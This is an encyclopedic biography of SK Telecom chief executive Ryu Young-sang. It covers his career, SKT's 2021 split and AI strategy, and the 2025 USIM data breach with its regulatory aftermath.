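# Ryu Young-sang: career at SK Telecom, years as chief executive and later role at SK Group

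## Education and rise through SK Telecom, to 2021

Ryu Young-sang is a South Korean telecommunications executive. He was chief executive of SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, from 1 November 2021 to 30 October 2025, and later became head of the AI Committee of SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK Telecom. His surname has two Korean spellings, 류 and 유, so its spelling varies in English sources. SK Telecom's own documents use Ryu Young-sang or Young Sang Ryu, while newspapers often use Yoo Young-sang or Yu Young-sang. Koo's newspaper report from the day of the appointment, *SK Telecom Appoints Yoo Sang-young as New CEO*, reverses the syllables of his given name. Ryu uses the English name James at work, and it appears in some conference programmes.

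SK Telecom (SKT) dates from 1984 and competes with two other network operators, KT and LG U+. It had 31.9 million subscribers in December 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2021* (2022). SK Group controls it through a holding company, SK Holdings, also known as SK Inc. At the end of 2020, SK Holdings owned 26.78 percent of SKT, and the group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, owned 18.44 percent of SK Holdings, according to SK Telecom's *Annual Report 2020*. The group's companies coordinate their strategy and senior appointments through the SUPEX Council, which has committees on subjects such as information technology and social value. Asia Economy's *SKT Park Jung-ho Promoted to Vice Chairman* describes a council meeting that settled executive appointments and reorganizations across the affiliates. Managers routinely move between SK companies, as Ryu did.

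### Education and posts

Ryu, born in May 1970, entered the industrial engineering department of Seoul National University in 1988. SK Telecom's *Form 6-K* (2018), a filing with the US securities regulator, dates the bachelor's degree to 1992, the master's to 1994 and an MBA to 2007, seven years after Ryu joined SKT. The form lists the MBA under "Washington University", the name of an institution in St. Louis. This appears to be a translation error, since a TM Forum speaker biography, *James Youngsang Ryu*, and the Korean profiles place the MBA at the University of Washington in Seattle.

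The six years between Ryu's master's degree and his arrival at SKT are the least certain part of his career. KoreaWho's *Ryu Young-sang* (2025) says he started at Samsung C&T, the Samsung group's trading and construction company. Asia Economy's *Yu Young-sang, SK Telecom CEO Leading the Market through Communication and Collaboration* (2023) says he started at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, where he worked in teams on management strategy and mobile business strategy and wrote dozens of papers. He could have held both jobs in that time. The account of the research institute job is more detailed, but SKT's filing lists no post before 2012, so it doesn't show where he started.

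From 2000 the employer is clear and only some of the dates are in doubt.

| Post | SK Telecom | Asia Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Business development, SKT | 2012–2014, as senior vice president | Team head in 2009, division head in 2014 |
| Business development, SK Holdings | 2015–2016, as executive vice president | Not listed |
| Strategic planning, SKT | Not listed | 2016 |
| Corporate Center, SKT | From 2017 | 2018, with the post of chief financial officer |

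KoreaWho places the second of these jobs at SK C&C, the group's information technology company, rather than SK Holdings. The two companies merged in 2015 under the SK Holdings name, so both accounts probably describe the same job. (An earlier version of the profile, KoreaWho's *Ryu Young-sang* (2024), places SK C&C before SKT, which no other account supports.) The filing is more reliable than the newspaper on when the Corporate Center post began, because SKT lodged it in March 2018, while Ryu held the post. It gives 2017 as the starting year. The newspaper's date of 2018 may be when Ryu also took the finance title. The exact start of the strategic planning job is unclear, but if both sources are right, Ryu left SK Holdings and began that job during 2016.

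Shareholders elected Ryu to SKT's board in March 2018 for a three-year term. At the same meeting they approved stock options for three executives, including 2,755 shares for Suh Sung-won, who then ran the mobile business, and 1,358 for Ryu. The difference suggests that Ryu ranked below Suh.

In his Corporate Center post, Ryu also spoke publicly about the company's financial results. Operating income fell 20.7 percent in the first quarter of 2018, to 325.5 billion won. SK Telecom (2018) attributed the fall to a new accounting rule, a discount that a growing number of customers were choosing instead of a handset subsidy, and larger subsidies for people on low incomes. The company had also just revised its plans and roaming charges in customers' favor. Ryu conceded that there "might be some concerns" about short-term earnings but argued that these changes would win customers' trust and so support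 profits later. Net income rose 18.8 percent to 693.4 billion won, more than twice the operating figure, because of SKT's share of the profits of the chipmaker SK Hynix.

### Hynix, ADT Caps and Toshiba

In 2012, SKT paid roughly 3.4 trillion won for a stake of about 21 percent in the memory chip maker Hynix. This was enough to bring the company into SK Group under the name SK Hynix. Chey became its chairman the same year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Chey Tae-Won*.

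Many people questioned at the time of the purchase whether the chip business could grow, according to Asia Economy. *"Breaking the Old Era's Rules" CEO Park Jeong-ho's 'Innovation and Dedication'*, Jo's 2020 portrait of Park Jung-ho, who ran the project, calls him a "gambler" for buying Hynix at the height of a semiconductor crisis. The purchase was risky because memory prices swing, whereas mobile subscriptions bring in much the same money every month. SK Hynix's revenue fell from 40.4 trillion won in 2018 to 27.0 trillion in 2019, then rose to 31.9 trillion in 2020. That was well above SKT's own consolidated 18.6 trillion, and the stake had by then become one of the main reasons to own SKT's shares.

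Sources differ on how large a role Ryu played in the acquisition. When SK Telecom announced his appointment as chief executive in November 2021, it credited him with "taking an integral part in the acquisition". Koo, reporting the same announcement, describes him as "overseeing" it. Asia Economy's *Yoo Young-sang's SK Telecom 2.0 Era... What the Organizational Restructuring Signifies* and Daum's *SK Telecom and SK Square appoint CEOs following split* both say that he led it. KoreaWho's 2024 edition describes Ryu as assisting Park, while its 2025 edition describes him as leading the acquisition.

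Asia Economy's account is preferable because it specifies Ryu's job. It says Park, as executive vice president and head of business development, was the project leader, while Ryu, who ran the business development team, was the project manager in charge of the practical work. This agrees with the company's careful wording, and both Asia Economy and Jo name Park as the one who led the purchase. Ryu's role as project manager may also explain why he has been described as having "led" it. He ran the work on the deal, but there is no good evidence that the idea or the decision to buy was his.

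The evidence for Ryu's role in the other two deals credited to him is weaker. In 2018 SKT acquired ADT Caps, South Korea's second-largest physical security company, and SK infosec, the country's largest information security company. It merged the two in March 2021, and the combined business became SK Shieldus. Ryu was head of the Corporate Center when SKT bought ADT Caps, so he probably had a part in the deal. TM Forum also credits him with an "integral part" in this deal and in the one for "Toshiba's Semiconductor business". KoreaWho lists Hynix, Toshiba and ADT Caps as acquisitions that Ryu led.

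That is wrong about Toshiba, because SK Group never acquired the company or its chip business. SK Hynix was a minority investor in the consortium, led by the American investment firm Bain Capital, that bought Toshiba's memory business in 2018. By then Ryu was working at SKT, not SK Hynix, and neither profile explains what he contributed. SKT's 2021 announcement mentions Hynix but not Toshiba.

### Park Jung-ho

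Park was Ryu's superior for much of the decade after Hynix. He began his first term as head of SKT in 2017, the year Ryu took over the Corporate Center. SK Telecom's *Results of the Extraordinary General Meeting of Shareholders* (2021) shows that by October 2021 they were the only two executive directors on the board. The following month, SKT split off its chip holdings into an investment company, SK Square. Park left to run it, and Ryu succeeded him as chief executive of SKT.

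KoreaWho writes that Park had strong trust in Ryu. Neither man has publicly described the relationship, so the evidence that Park was Ryu's mentor is mostly the close match between their careers. Park was close to Chey, and Jo reports that people in the group called him the chairman's right-hand man. A manager Park trusted was therefore only one person removed from the head of SK Group, which may have helped Ryu as much as any single deal.

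Park and Ryu differed in manner. Jo describes Park in jeans at a four-hour streamed meeting in June 2020, answering employees' comments one after another and proposing that staff in their twenties and thirties have a say before the company launched a service. Asia Economy quotes employees who call Ryu "the type who quietly does what is necessary". He seldom spoke to the press. The finance team still seems to have liked him, as its members had a trophy made with the inscription "Oh Captain, My Captain James" when he left the chief financial officer's post in 2019.

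### The mobile business, 2019 to 2021

Ryu left finance to become president of the mobile network operator (MNO) business, which sells mobile service to the public. It was the core of the company, bringing in 11.4 trillion won of SKT's 17.7 trillion in revenue in 2019. Suh had run it in 2018. Lee Hyung-hee, later a vice chairman of the SUPEX Council, had run it in 2014 and 2015, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lee Hyung-Hee*.

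SKT began selling fifth-generation (5G) mobile plans in April 2019. The company calls this the first commercial 5G service in the world, and TM Forum says that Ryu "led the successful launch". He had been in the job for about three months at most, however, and largely inherited the technology and the launch plan. SKT was already presenting itself as a 5G company in the first quarter of 2018, when it bought IDQ, a Swiss maker of quantum encryption equipment, and tested two self-driving cars that communicated with each other. It listed both the purchase and the test as steps toward 5G.

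Ryu's division was responsible for building out the network and finding customers for it. Spending on the network rose from 1.7 trillion won in 2018 to 2.5 trillion in 2019, then fell to 1.9 trillion in 2020. SKT had 5.48 million 5G subscribers at the end of 2020, 46 percent of the national total, and 10.19 million by January 2022, two months after Ryu's promotion.

Koo credits Ryu with making SKT the number one in 5G subscribers. SKT did lead in 5G, but it was already number one in mobile service overall. According to SK Telecom, KT and LG U+, together with the resellers that lease their networks, had 55.7 percent of all wireless subscribers at the end of 2021, which leaves about 44 percent for SKT and the resellers on its network. The dates and definitions do not match exactly, but a 46 percent share of 5G is close to what SKT would have had if its existing customers had moved to 5G at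 the same rate as everyone else's. Ryu inherited a lead and kept it through a change of technology, which companies sometimes fail to do.

The financial results are stronger evidence in Ryu's favor. The division's revenue grew 2.8 percent in 2020, to 11.7 trillion won, and its operating profit grew 7.5 percent, to 1.02 trillion. Ryu had been explaining falling profits to shareholders two years earlier, and SK Telecom called the 2020 results a turnaround. It attributed the revenue growth to 5G subscribers, who generally pay for more expensive plans.

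South Korea's population fell in 2020 for the first time, which Park described in the annual report as a problem for the mobile business in particular. The division had measured its success in phone lines, but under Ryu it made a new plan to sell more than phone service and become what SKT called an "AI-based subscription service company". Customers would pay regular fees for everyday goods and services from other firms, and software would recommend which ones to take. The first offers included children's education from Woongjin Thinkbig, rented household appliances from SK Magic and baked goods from the chain Paris Baguette. For 2021, SKT planned to bundle subscriptions, set up a specialist shop and open its membership scheme to all 50 million people in the country, including its rivals' customers.

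The same goes for the metaverse, then a fashionable name for shared virtual worlds where people meet as avatars. SKT came to it through content for 5G phones. In October 2020 it enlarged Jump Studio, which uses 106 cameras to make three-dimensional recordings of performers, and moved it into SKT's Seoul headquarters. Customers included entertainment companies that wanted virtual versions of their stars for online concerts. SKT was also taking its Jump apps for augmented and virtual reality abroad with partners such as PCCW of Hong Kong.

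SK Telecom said in 2021 that Ryu, its incoming chief executive, had "steered the company" toward subscription and metaverse services. Its later staff list supports this, since both businesses grew out of the division Ryu had run. SK Telecom's *Form 20-F* (2023), an annual report to the US regulator, lists a former head of the 5G mobile business group as head of the metaverse business, and a head of subscription services who came from 5G marketing.

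TM Forum's further claim that Ryu led the launch of the country's largest streaming video service is harder to accept. The service is presumably Wavve, which SKT set up with three broadcasters in 2019, and Jo counts it among Park's achievements. Media was also a separate division with its own head. Asia Economy's *This Year's Keywords Are AI and Governance* reports that at the March 2021 shareholders' meeting, which re-elected Ryu to the board, he presented the mobile business and Choi Jin-hwan presented media.

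Ryu also held his first known post in AI during this period. KoreaWho lists him as head of Apollo, a task force on AI strategy, alongside his mobile job and before he became chief executive. It gives no dates and does not say what the task force produced. Neither SKT's announcement of November 2021 nor the list of Ryu's earlier posts in its 2023 filing mentions the task force.

SKT's interest in AI predated Apollo. Its voice assistant, NUGU, had more than 3 million monthly users in early 2018, when Ryu was still in finance. In November 2020 the company unveiled the Sapeon X220, an AI chip for data centers. In the annual report for 2020, Park told shareholders that SKT aimed to become an AI-based company, and a chart in the same report shows AI as an umbrella over all its services.

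## Appointment as chief executive and the AI company strategy, 2021 to 2025

### The split of November 2021

SK Telecom (SKT) announced on 14 April 2021 that it would split in two because of its low share price. Cha reports in *SKT Surpasses Telecom Companies After 37 Years* that SKT wanted the market to value its telecom, chip and newer technology businesses in full. SKT owned roughly a fifth of SK Hynix, which then had a market value of about 100 trillion won, so the stake alone should have been worth about 20 trillion won. Yet SKT's entire market value at the end of March was about 22 trillion won. Investors were either paying almost nothing for the country's largest mobile operator or heavily discounting the chip stake because a phone company held it. Some forecasts put the two companies' combined value after the split at about 30 trillion won.

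Existing shareholders received shares in both companies. SK Telecom set the ratio by net assets, at about 61 percent for the surviving company and 39 percent for the new one, SK Square, and split each old share into five at the same time. A shareholder with 20 SK Telecom shares ended up with 60 in the surviving company, 39 in SK Square and a small cash payment for the fractional shares.

SK Square took 16 companies, including SK Hynix, ADT Caps, the online retailer 11st, the navigation business T Map Mobility, the app store One Store, the streaming service Wavve and the encryption firm IDQ. SKT kept the mobile network, the fixed-line and pay television company SK Broadband, and several smaller service companies. Hynix and ADT Caps, two of Ryu's earlier deals, therefore left SKT just as he took charge of it.

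Shareholders approved the split on 12 October with 99.95 percent in favor, according to Mobile World Live. Park moved to SK Square, which took the investments, and aimed to raise its net asset value nearly threefold, to 75 trillion won, by 2025. SK Telecom kept mostly the business Ryu had run since 2019. The board made him chief executive on 1 November, the day the split took effect.

Under Ryu, SKT had to rely on its own earnings. Lim's *Yoo Young-sang SK Telecom CEO "Will Pursue Strategic Mergers and Acquisitions"* reports that in 2021 it made a net profit of 2.42 trillion won on an operating profit of only 1.39 trillion, thanks to its share of Hynix's profits. Net profit in 2022, the first full year after the split, was 0.95 trillion won, according to SK Telecom's *Annual Report 2024*.

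### The first-day program and the revenue target

Ryu presented his program to employees on the afternoon of his appointment. SK Telecom's *SKT's CEO Announces Vision to Become AI & Digital Service Company* sets out his plan to turn SKT into an "AI & Digital Infrastructure Service Company" with three lines of business. The fixed and wireless telecommunications business would keep expanding 5G coverage. AI services would include a new "AI Agent" covering the products of SKT and its affiliates, along with the subscription service T Universe and the metaverse platform ifland, which SKT had launched that summer and autumn while Ryu ran the mobile business. Digital infrastructure would cover data centers, cloud computing and connected industrial equipment. TelecomTV thought much of the plan suited a new kind of digital services company better than a conventional phone operator.

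SKT also set a 2025 revenue target of 22 trillion won. The target predated Ryu's appointment, as Mobile World Live had reported it on 12 October, while Park was still in charge. SKT's release, S&P Global (2021) and Cha, in *SKT 2.0 Leader CEO Yoo Young-sang*, all give the same figure for 1 November, the day Ryu was appointed. On an earnings call on 9 February 2022, he told investors that the target was 23 trillion. KoreaWho mistakenly dates the higher figure to the day of his appointment.

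Either figure required rapid growth. SKT's consolidated revenue of 18.6 trillion won in 2020 included businesses that later moved to SK Square. Without them, revenue was about 15 trillion won, so reaching 22 trillion meant growing 47 percent in five years. In TelecomTV's breakdown, enterprise revenue would more than triple, from 1.4 trillion to 4.5 trillion won, while telecommunications revenue would grow about 4 percent a year and still make up 72 percent of sales in 2025.

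On the February call Ryu said that media, enterprise services and "AIVERSE", a unit combining AI with the metaverse, would together grow from 18 to 36 percent of revenue. He also wanted ifland to grow from 1.1 million monthly users to more than 30 million worldwide by 2025. The metaverse soon dropped out of the plan. In the annual report for 2024, SKT's description of its consumer AI business covers two AI assistants and omits ifland.

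On Ryu's first day as chief executive, SKT and SK Broadband reorganized into shared consumer and business divisions, each a company-in-company (CIC) with its own head and budget. He told investors in February 2022 that the two companies had effectively become one system and that he wasn't considering a merger. That December he also became chief executive of SK Broadband, according to Asia Economy's *Yoo Young-sang Appointed CEO of SKT and Concurrently CEO of SKB*. KoreaWho says he held the job for seven months in 2023 before becoming chairman of its board. During these years he also chaired the SUPEX Council's committee on information and communications technology (ICT) and, according to TM Forum, led SK Group's AI task force. Outside the group he chaired an industry association, the Korea Association for ICT Promotion (KAIT).

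### A., the personal assistant

Ryu's case for turning SKT into an AI company started from the problem that phone companies have many customers but little contact with them. People deal with the apps of large technology firms instead, he told reporters in Barcelona in February 2023. Oh's transcript, *Yoo Young-sang, SKT CEO* (2023), records him admitting that SKT's streaming and other services had failed to beat established ones. He thought AI could give the company another chance to compete. Microsoft, with about 3 percent of the search market, was using AI to challenge Google, which had more than 80 percent. He said SKT's technology was not superior, but the company could move first because it had few existing services to lose.

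The main product of this thinking was A. (pronounced "A dot"), a phone assistant. Its launch date varies between accounts because it launched twice. SK Telecom's *SKT Introduces New AI Service 'A.'* (2022) announced an open test version for Android on 16 May 2022, and the full launch followed on 26 September 2023. Ryu was closely involved between the two launches. A December 2022 staff notice, Newspim's *[인사] SK텔레콤*, lists him first among the members of the A. task force's planning team.

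In 2023 Ryu wanted A. to be both Jarvis, the capable butler of the *Iron Man* films, and Samantha, the AI companion in *Her*. When reporters asked how it would make money, he said that "we haven't imagined much yet", but that people would pay somehow, through subscriptions, advertising or shopping, once each had a close relationship with an agent. The features that caught on were more practical, and SKT lists recording and summarizing iPhone calls first among them.

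By March 2025 A. had 8.9 million subscribers and 7.4 million monthly users, according to Asia Economy's *SKT Announces 'How to Make Money with AI' 2.0* (2025). These numbers are large for a domestic service, but SKT had an advantage in reaching them. As Ryu had pointed out, a phone company can install its app on handsets before selling them. He wanted 12 million monthly users by the end of 2025 and eventually 100 million, about twice the population of South Korea.

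### The AI Pyramid and its revision

Ryu presented the AI Pyramid on the day of A.'s full launch. It sorted what SKT was already doing into three layers and committed the company to spending more. SK Telecom said AI would account for 33 percent of its investment from 2024 to 2028, up from 12 percent over the previous five years, and that revenue would reach 25 trillion won by 2028. Revenue would have to grow about 42 percent from its 2023 level in five years. The 2021 plan had required nearly the same growth, and two years of that plan had already passed. According to The Korea Times (2023), Ryu told reporters that a "gold rush" in AI had begun and that a greater focus on it would help SKT to "be better valued by the market". Park had also given much the same reason, a higher market valuation, for the split.

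He revised the pyramid in March 2025 at Mobile World Congress, the industry's annual trade fair in Barcelona.

| Layer | AI Pyramid, September 2023 | AI Pyramid 2.0, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | AI infrastructure: data centers, chips from SKT's company Sapeon, and language models | AI data centers, from rented processors to very large sites |
| Middle | AI transformation ("AIX"): AI in SKT's mobile, broadband and enterprise businesses, and in new fields such as air taxis and healthcare | AI sold to other companies, including the office assistant A. Biz, cloud services and tools for factories |
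| Top | AI services: A. | AI for consumers: A. in Korea and Aster abroad |

The middle layer changed most. In 2023 much of it was about SKT using AI itself, and the company expected AI to cut costs in the mobile business by 20 to 30 percent in the medium to long term. In 2025 every layer included something to sell. *For the Renaissance of SK Telecom*, Ryu's message to employees, explains why. Most phone companies work on what he called the demand side, using AI to run their networks and marketing more cheaply. SKT would keep doing this under the name "operation improvement", but growth would have to come from the supply side, selling AI to others using what it had learned as a user.

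Ryu expected data centers, the bottom layer, to bring in money soonest, followed by business customers and then consumers. He ranked the eventual size of these markets in the opposite order, and started with data centers. In December 2024, SKT had begun renting out about 300 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, from its Gasan data center. It planned container-sized centers that take three months to build, dedicated centers for single customers, and a 100-megawatt site outside the Seoul area with room for about 60,000 GPUs. It also planned to bring A. Biz to 21 SK companies within the year. These companies gave SKT a ready first market, though sales to them are weaker evidence of demand than sales to outside customers.

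### Partners and investments

SKT called its approach "self-reliance and collaboration", meaning that it would build some technology itself and get the rest from partners. It developed its own language model, A.X, while also offering models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryu doubted that SKT could beat Google or Microsoft with a general model, so he favored one specialized for phone companies. By March 2025 A.X had replaced ChatGPT in A.'s call summaries, which SKT said cut the cost by 65 percent.

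The Global Telco AI Alliance was Ryu's attempt to expand such services beyond Korea. He said in 2023 that One Store and Wavve had done well at home but never reached a global scale, and that A. would also face barriers of language and culture. Phone companies in other countries could adapt a common model for their own customers. SKT formed the alliance that year with Deutsche Telekom, the Emirati operator e& and Singtel of Singapore. SK Telecom's *Annual Report 2023* shows that SoftBank of Japan joined in February 2024, when the alliance formally launched, although the annual report for 2024 lists it among the founders of 2023.

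In June 2024 the five agreed to set up a joint venture, subject to regulators' approval, to develop a multilingual model for telecommunications. Deutsche Telekom said the venture could reach about 1.3 billion customers in 50 countries, a figure that counts everyone the members serve. In March 2025 SK Telecom (2025) still described the model as something the partners would develop.

Ryu announced the K-AI Alliance, a group of Korean AI companies, in Barcelona on 26 February 2023. He called it "my ambition" and wanted it to include more than half of the country's AI experts. SK Telecom lists seven initial partners, Sapeon, Bespin Global, Moloco, Konan Technology, Swit, Phantom AI and Tuat. Some of them already had ties to SK Telecom, which had founded Sapeon and invested 22.4 billion won in Konan in 2022. Four more companies joined that June, KED Global counted 18 members in July 2024, and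 there were 30 by March 2025. These counts don't show how many experts the alliance gathered or how much business its members did together.

In August 2023, SKT made its best-known investment, putting $100 million into Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The two companies planned to build a model for phone companies together. SKT also bought stakes in the AI search company Perplexity, the GPU cloud company Lambda and the infrastructure company Penguin Solutions. By the end of 2024, it had invested more than 600 billion won in AI companies at home and abroad, about a fifth of it in Anthropic.

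In August 2025 Ryu said that Anthropic's value had grown more than fiftyfold in two years, according to Asia Economy's *SK Telecom CEO Yoo Youngsang*. The value of SKT's stake will have grown by less if Anthropic issued new shares to other investors in that time. Ryu insisted that SKT invested more for alliances than for financial returns. By that standard, whether SKT gained products it could sell is a better test of the investment than Anthropic's valuation.

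### Responsible AI and national policy

Ryu said little about AI safety as chief executive. He addressed it most fully on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies, in a speech to digital ministers from 17 countries. SK Telecom's *SKT 유영상 CEO, AI 서울 정상회의서 제안* (2024) summarizes the speech. Ryu discussed the electricity that data centers use, biased or false answers, and fake news. He praised a government event where participants had looked for weaknesses in models from SKT, Naver and other Korean companies.

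He then proposed that leading countries help others gain access to AI infrastructure, that governments and companies work on creating new jobs, and that they jointly develop technical and policy measures against problems such as biased training data. Only the last proposal is mainly about safety. Ryu said the world needed to think seriously about safety but should give balanced attention to innovation. SKT's summary mentions no risk of people losing control of advanced AI.

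In Barcelona in 2023, after the chief technology officer had answered a question on ethics, Ryu said that very strict safeguards had made SKT's A. "less fun" because it refused to answer whenever something looked slightly odd. He said that too much safety could be a problem and that deciding where to draw the line was "somewhat an art".

In the annual report for 2023, Ryu promised shareholders an AI charter, both to speed up the AI Pyramid and to make the technology reliable. SKT credits its AI governance system to Jung Jai-hun, the former judge who later succeeded Ryu, as Asia Economy reports in *SK Telecom Appoints Former Judge Jaeheon Jung as New CEO*. Jung was chief governance officer and headed the AI governance unit that SKT set up in January 2024. That March, SKT published a set of principles called "T.H.E. AI", for "by Telco, for Humanity, with Ethics AI".

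In October 2024 SKT turned the principles into a code of conduct, added it to the company's regulations and had all employees pledge to follow it. The code calls for safe handling of user data, services that work without bias, and respect for non-discrimination and non-violence, according to Asia Economy's *SKT Presents 'Responsible AI' Code of Conduct*. SKT was also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. In September 2025 it opened an internal portal that gives each AI service a checklist based on its level of risk. The business team does part of the assessment itself, according to Asia Economy's *"Enhancing Trust in AI Services"... SK Telecom Launches 'AI Governance Portal'*. SKT wrote these procedures and largely checks its own compliance.

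In August 2025 Ryu described government support as a catalyst that let private companies move actively. The government had just chosen SKT's team for its project to develop a Korean foundation model, a large general model on which other AI products run. Ryu attributed the choice to SKT's experience, saying that it had built its own models since the days of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. He also noted that SKT had supplied 190 billion of the first 300 billion won in a joint investment fund with the government. As a model developer and data center owner, SKT stood to gain from the policies he was supporting.

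### Results by the end of 2024

SKT's revenue rose every year under Ryu, but slowly.

| Year | Revenue (trillion won) | Operating profit (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16.75 | 1.39 |
| 2022 | 17.31 | 1.61 |
| 2023 | 17.61 | 1.75 |
| 2024 | 17.94 | 1.82 |

Operating profit grew 31 percent over the three years, while revenue grew 7 percent, and in 2024 the operating margin passed 10 percent for the first time in a decade. This is a good record for the head of a mature phone company, but it left revenue far short of the 22 trillion won target for 2025. Revenue grew 1.9 percent in 2024 and would have had to grow almost 23 percent in 2025 to meet the target, so the goal was practically out of reach before the data breach in April 2025.

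It is unclear how much of SK Telecom's revenue came from AI. In the annual report for 2023, Ryu promised to start publishing financial results for the AI businesses. In the following year's report, he said they had begun to make a profit and that cloud services, AI contact centers and data centers had grown at double-digit rates. But that report's financial highlights divide revenue only into wireless, fixed-line and other businesses. Wireless made up 74 percent of the total in 2024, compared with 75 percent in 2022, which suggests that the new businesses were still too small to change the mix much. Ryu attributed the higher operating profit to cost savings, which AI may have helped achieve.

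Outside doubts were mainly about profit, and they continued after Ryu stepped down as chief executive. In 2026 IEEE ComSoc's *South Korea's top 3 telcos reinvent themselves as "AI Companies"* cited industry officials who saw profitability as the next test for SKT, KT and LG U+. Ryu had largely conceded the point. He warned shareholders in the 2023 report that the AI businesses would take time to reach the scale they needed to be profitable, and told employees in July 2024 that it was time to work out how to earn money from AI. In the next report he wrote that "we need to become a supplier of AI, not just a user". That aim explains the 2025 pyramid, but the plan could not yet show whether SKT would make money from AI.

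### The AI company-in-company

On 25 September 2025, Ryu told employees that SKT would combine its scattered AI businesses into a company-in-company that he would head. IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom forms AI CIC in-house company to pursue internal AI innovation* (2025) reports that SKT planned to invest about 5 trillion won in AI over five years and to reach annual AI sales of more than 5 trillion won by 2030. The mobile business would make up the rest of SKT, so the company would again have two parts, four years after the split.

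The sales goal was equal to 28 percent of SKT's 2024 revenue. The investment came to about 1 trillion won a year. SKT had spent 3 trillion won on facilities in 2021, so this was roughly in line with the one-third share for AI that Ryu had promised in 2023. The sales figure for AI alone was new, and investors could eventually judge the strategy against it.

Ryu listed what he thought the company had achieved, including 10 million subscribers to A., the government's choice of SKT's model team and the start of a large AI data center in Ulsan. He said the new unit would help SKT "restore the trust of customers and the market" and contribute to the national AI strategy. SKT planned to publish the unit's detailed structure at the end of October. On 30 October it named Jung to replace Ryu as chief executive.

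## The 2025 data breach and replacement as chief executive

### The breach

On 18 April 2025, SKT noticed an unusually large volume of data leaving its network. Hackers had copied 9.82 gigabytes of records from three servers that store data for subscribers' USIMs, the cards that identify them to the mobile network. The records included phone numbers, subscriber identification numbers and the secret keys the network uses to check that a card is genuine. A criminal with this data might be able to copy a subscriber's card and use the copy in another phone to receive that person's calls and texts, including the codes banks send to verify a customer's identity.

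The Ministry of Science and ICT led an investigation with private experts and announced the final findings on 4 July. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025) reports that the hackers first entered SKT's systems on 6 August 2021, more than three and a half years before the theft. Ryu, who was then running the mobile business, became chief executive less than three months later. The hackers reached the subscriber servers that December, his second month in the post, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government*.

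The theft affected practically all of SKT's customers. The ministry counted 26.96 million subscriber identification numbers. The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, counted 23,244,649 users of 4G and 5G services, including customers of the resellers on SKT's network (Asia Business Daily, *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion KRW*, 2025).

Investigators found no harm from copied cards but could not rule out every risk. The government and SKT said at first that a copied card would not work without the handset's identification number, and that the hackers did not have these numbers. But in May, investigators found an infected server that held 290,000 of them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of SKT Customer Device ID Leak Raises Concerns Over Cloned Phones*. The surviving logs showed no sign that the numbers had leaked, but SKT had no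 logs for about two and a half years of the intrusion.

Many of the failings were basic. SKT stored the authentication keys without encryption, although KT and LG U+ encrypted theirs. In February 2022, Ryu's fourth month as chief executive, a server restarted abnormally. SKT dealt with the problem internally and checked only one of six logs. The vice minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, said SKT would have found the hackers if it had checked the other five.

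The privacy regulator blamed management as well as technology. TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach* quotes its finding that SKT's chief privacy officer had authority over websites and apps but not over the network, where the theft happened. The officer did not know how the network side handled personal data. This finding bears most directly on Ryu, because a chief executive can decide how far that officer's authority extends.

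Officials have disagreed about how much SKT knew in 2022. The ministry said the company had found an infected server that year and failed to report it. But in July 2026 an official at the privacy regulator said that SKT had not knowingly left a 2022 infection unreported, and that the earlier intrusion had come to light during the 2025 investigation (quoted in 안, 2026, *'개인정보 유출' SKT 1348억, KT 540억*). This remark is hard to reconcile with the regulator's own 2025 decision, which said that SKT had confirmed the hackers' access to a subscriber server in February 2022.

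SKT was also late in reporting the 2025 theft. The law required a report within 24 hours, but SKT detected the problem on 18 April and told the Korea Internet & Security Agency on 20 April, according to The Korea Times' *SKT to exempt early termination fees over customer data breach* (2025). Ryu conceded that SKT had missed the deadline for the hack itself. He said SKT had discovered the data leak only on 19 April and reported it in time, according to MLex's *South Korea's SK Telecom apologizes for data breach, admits missing reporting deadline* (2025). The ministry still found that SKT had broken the law. It also referred the company to investigators for handing over two servers in a condition that made forensic analysis impossible.

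### Apology and testimony

Ryu apologized at a press conference on 25 April and offered every customer a free replacement USIM card, starting three days later. The Korea Herald reports that 2.4 million people had by then signed up for SKT's USIM protection service, which guards against copied cards. The service had 50,000 users when the breach began to emerge.

On 30 April Ryu told a National Assembly committee that SKT would need at least three months to supply replacement cards to all 25 million subscribers. He argued that the protection service was about as safe as a new card, and said that he and SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, were relying on it themselves. *SK Telecom scrambles to restore trust after massive data breach* (Jo, 2025) reports that more than 70,000 customers moved to other major carriers in the first two days of the replacement program.

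At the same hearing Ryu called the attack "the worst hacking incident in the history of the telecommunications industry" and admitted that "our initial response was lacking in many ways". The next day Kwon Young-se, who led the People Power Party's emergency committee, said it would be no surprise if a company that responded so poorly had to close (Asia Business Daily, *People Power Party*). Chey apologized publicly on 7 May and called the breach a matter of national security (Ahn, 2025, *SK chief apologizes over SK Telecom data leak*).

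### The cancellation fees

The longest argument was over the fee that customers normally pay to leave a phone contract early. SKT's own terms waive the fee when the company is at fault, and lawmakers wanted SKT to let customers leave without paying it. Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Seeks Chey Taewon's Testimony to Hear SKT's Stance* reports that Ryu gave no definite answer on 30 April, and that the committee scheduled a vote that afternoon on summoning Chey.

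When Ryu returned to the Assembly on 8 May, he said that waiving cancellation fees might lead more than 2.5 million people to leave. At an average of 100,000 won each, the lost fees would come to 250 billion won. In the worst case, he estimated, as many as five million would leave within a month and SKT would lose up to 7 trillion won, including three years of lost revenue (Kim, 2025, *SK Telecom could lose up to $5 billion*). At Ryu's own average, the fees for five million people would be only 0.5 trillion won, so nearly all of the projected loss was revenue from departing customers rather than waived fees.

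Ryu also raised fairness to other customers, and said the board had met twice without reaching a decision. He told the committee that SKT would have to comply if the government ordered a waiver, according to Asia Business Daily's *Final Decision on Penalty Fee Waiver Expected After June*. The ministry wasn't ready to order one, because its first round of legal advice was unclear. It consulted five legal advisers again as the investigation ended, and four found SKT negligent.

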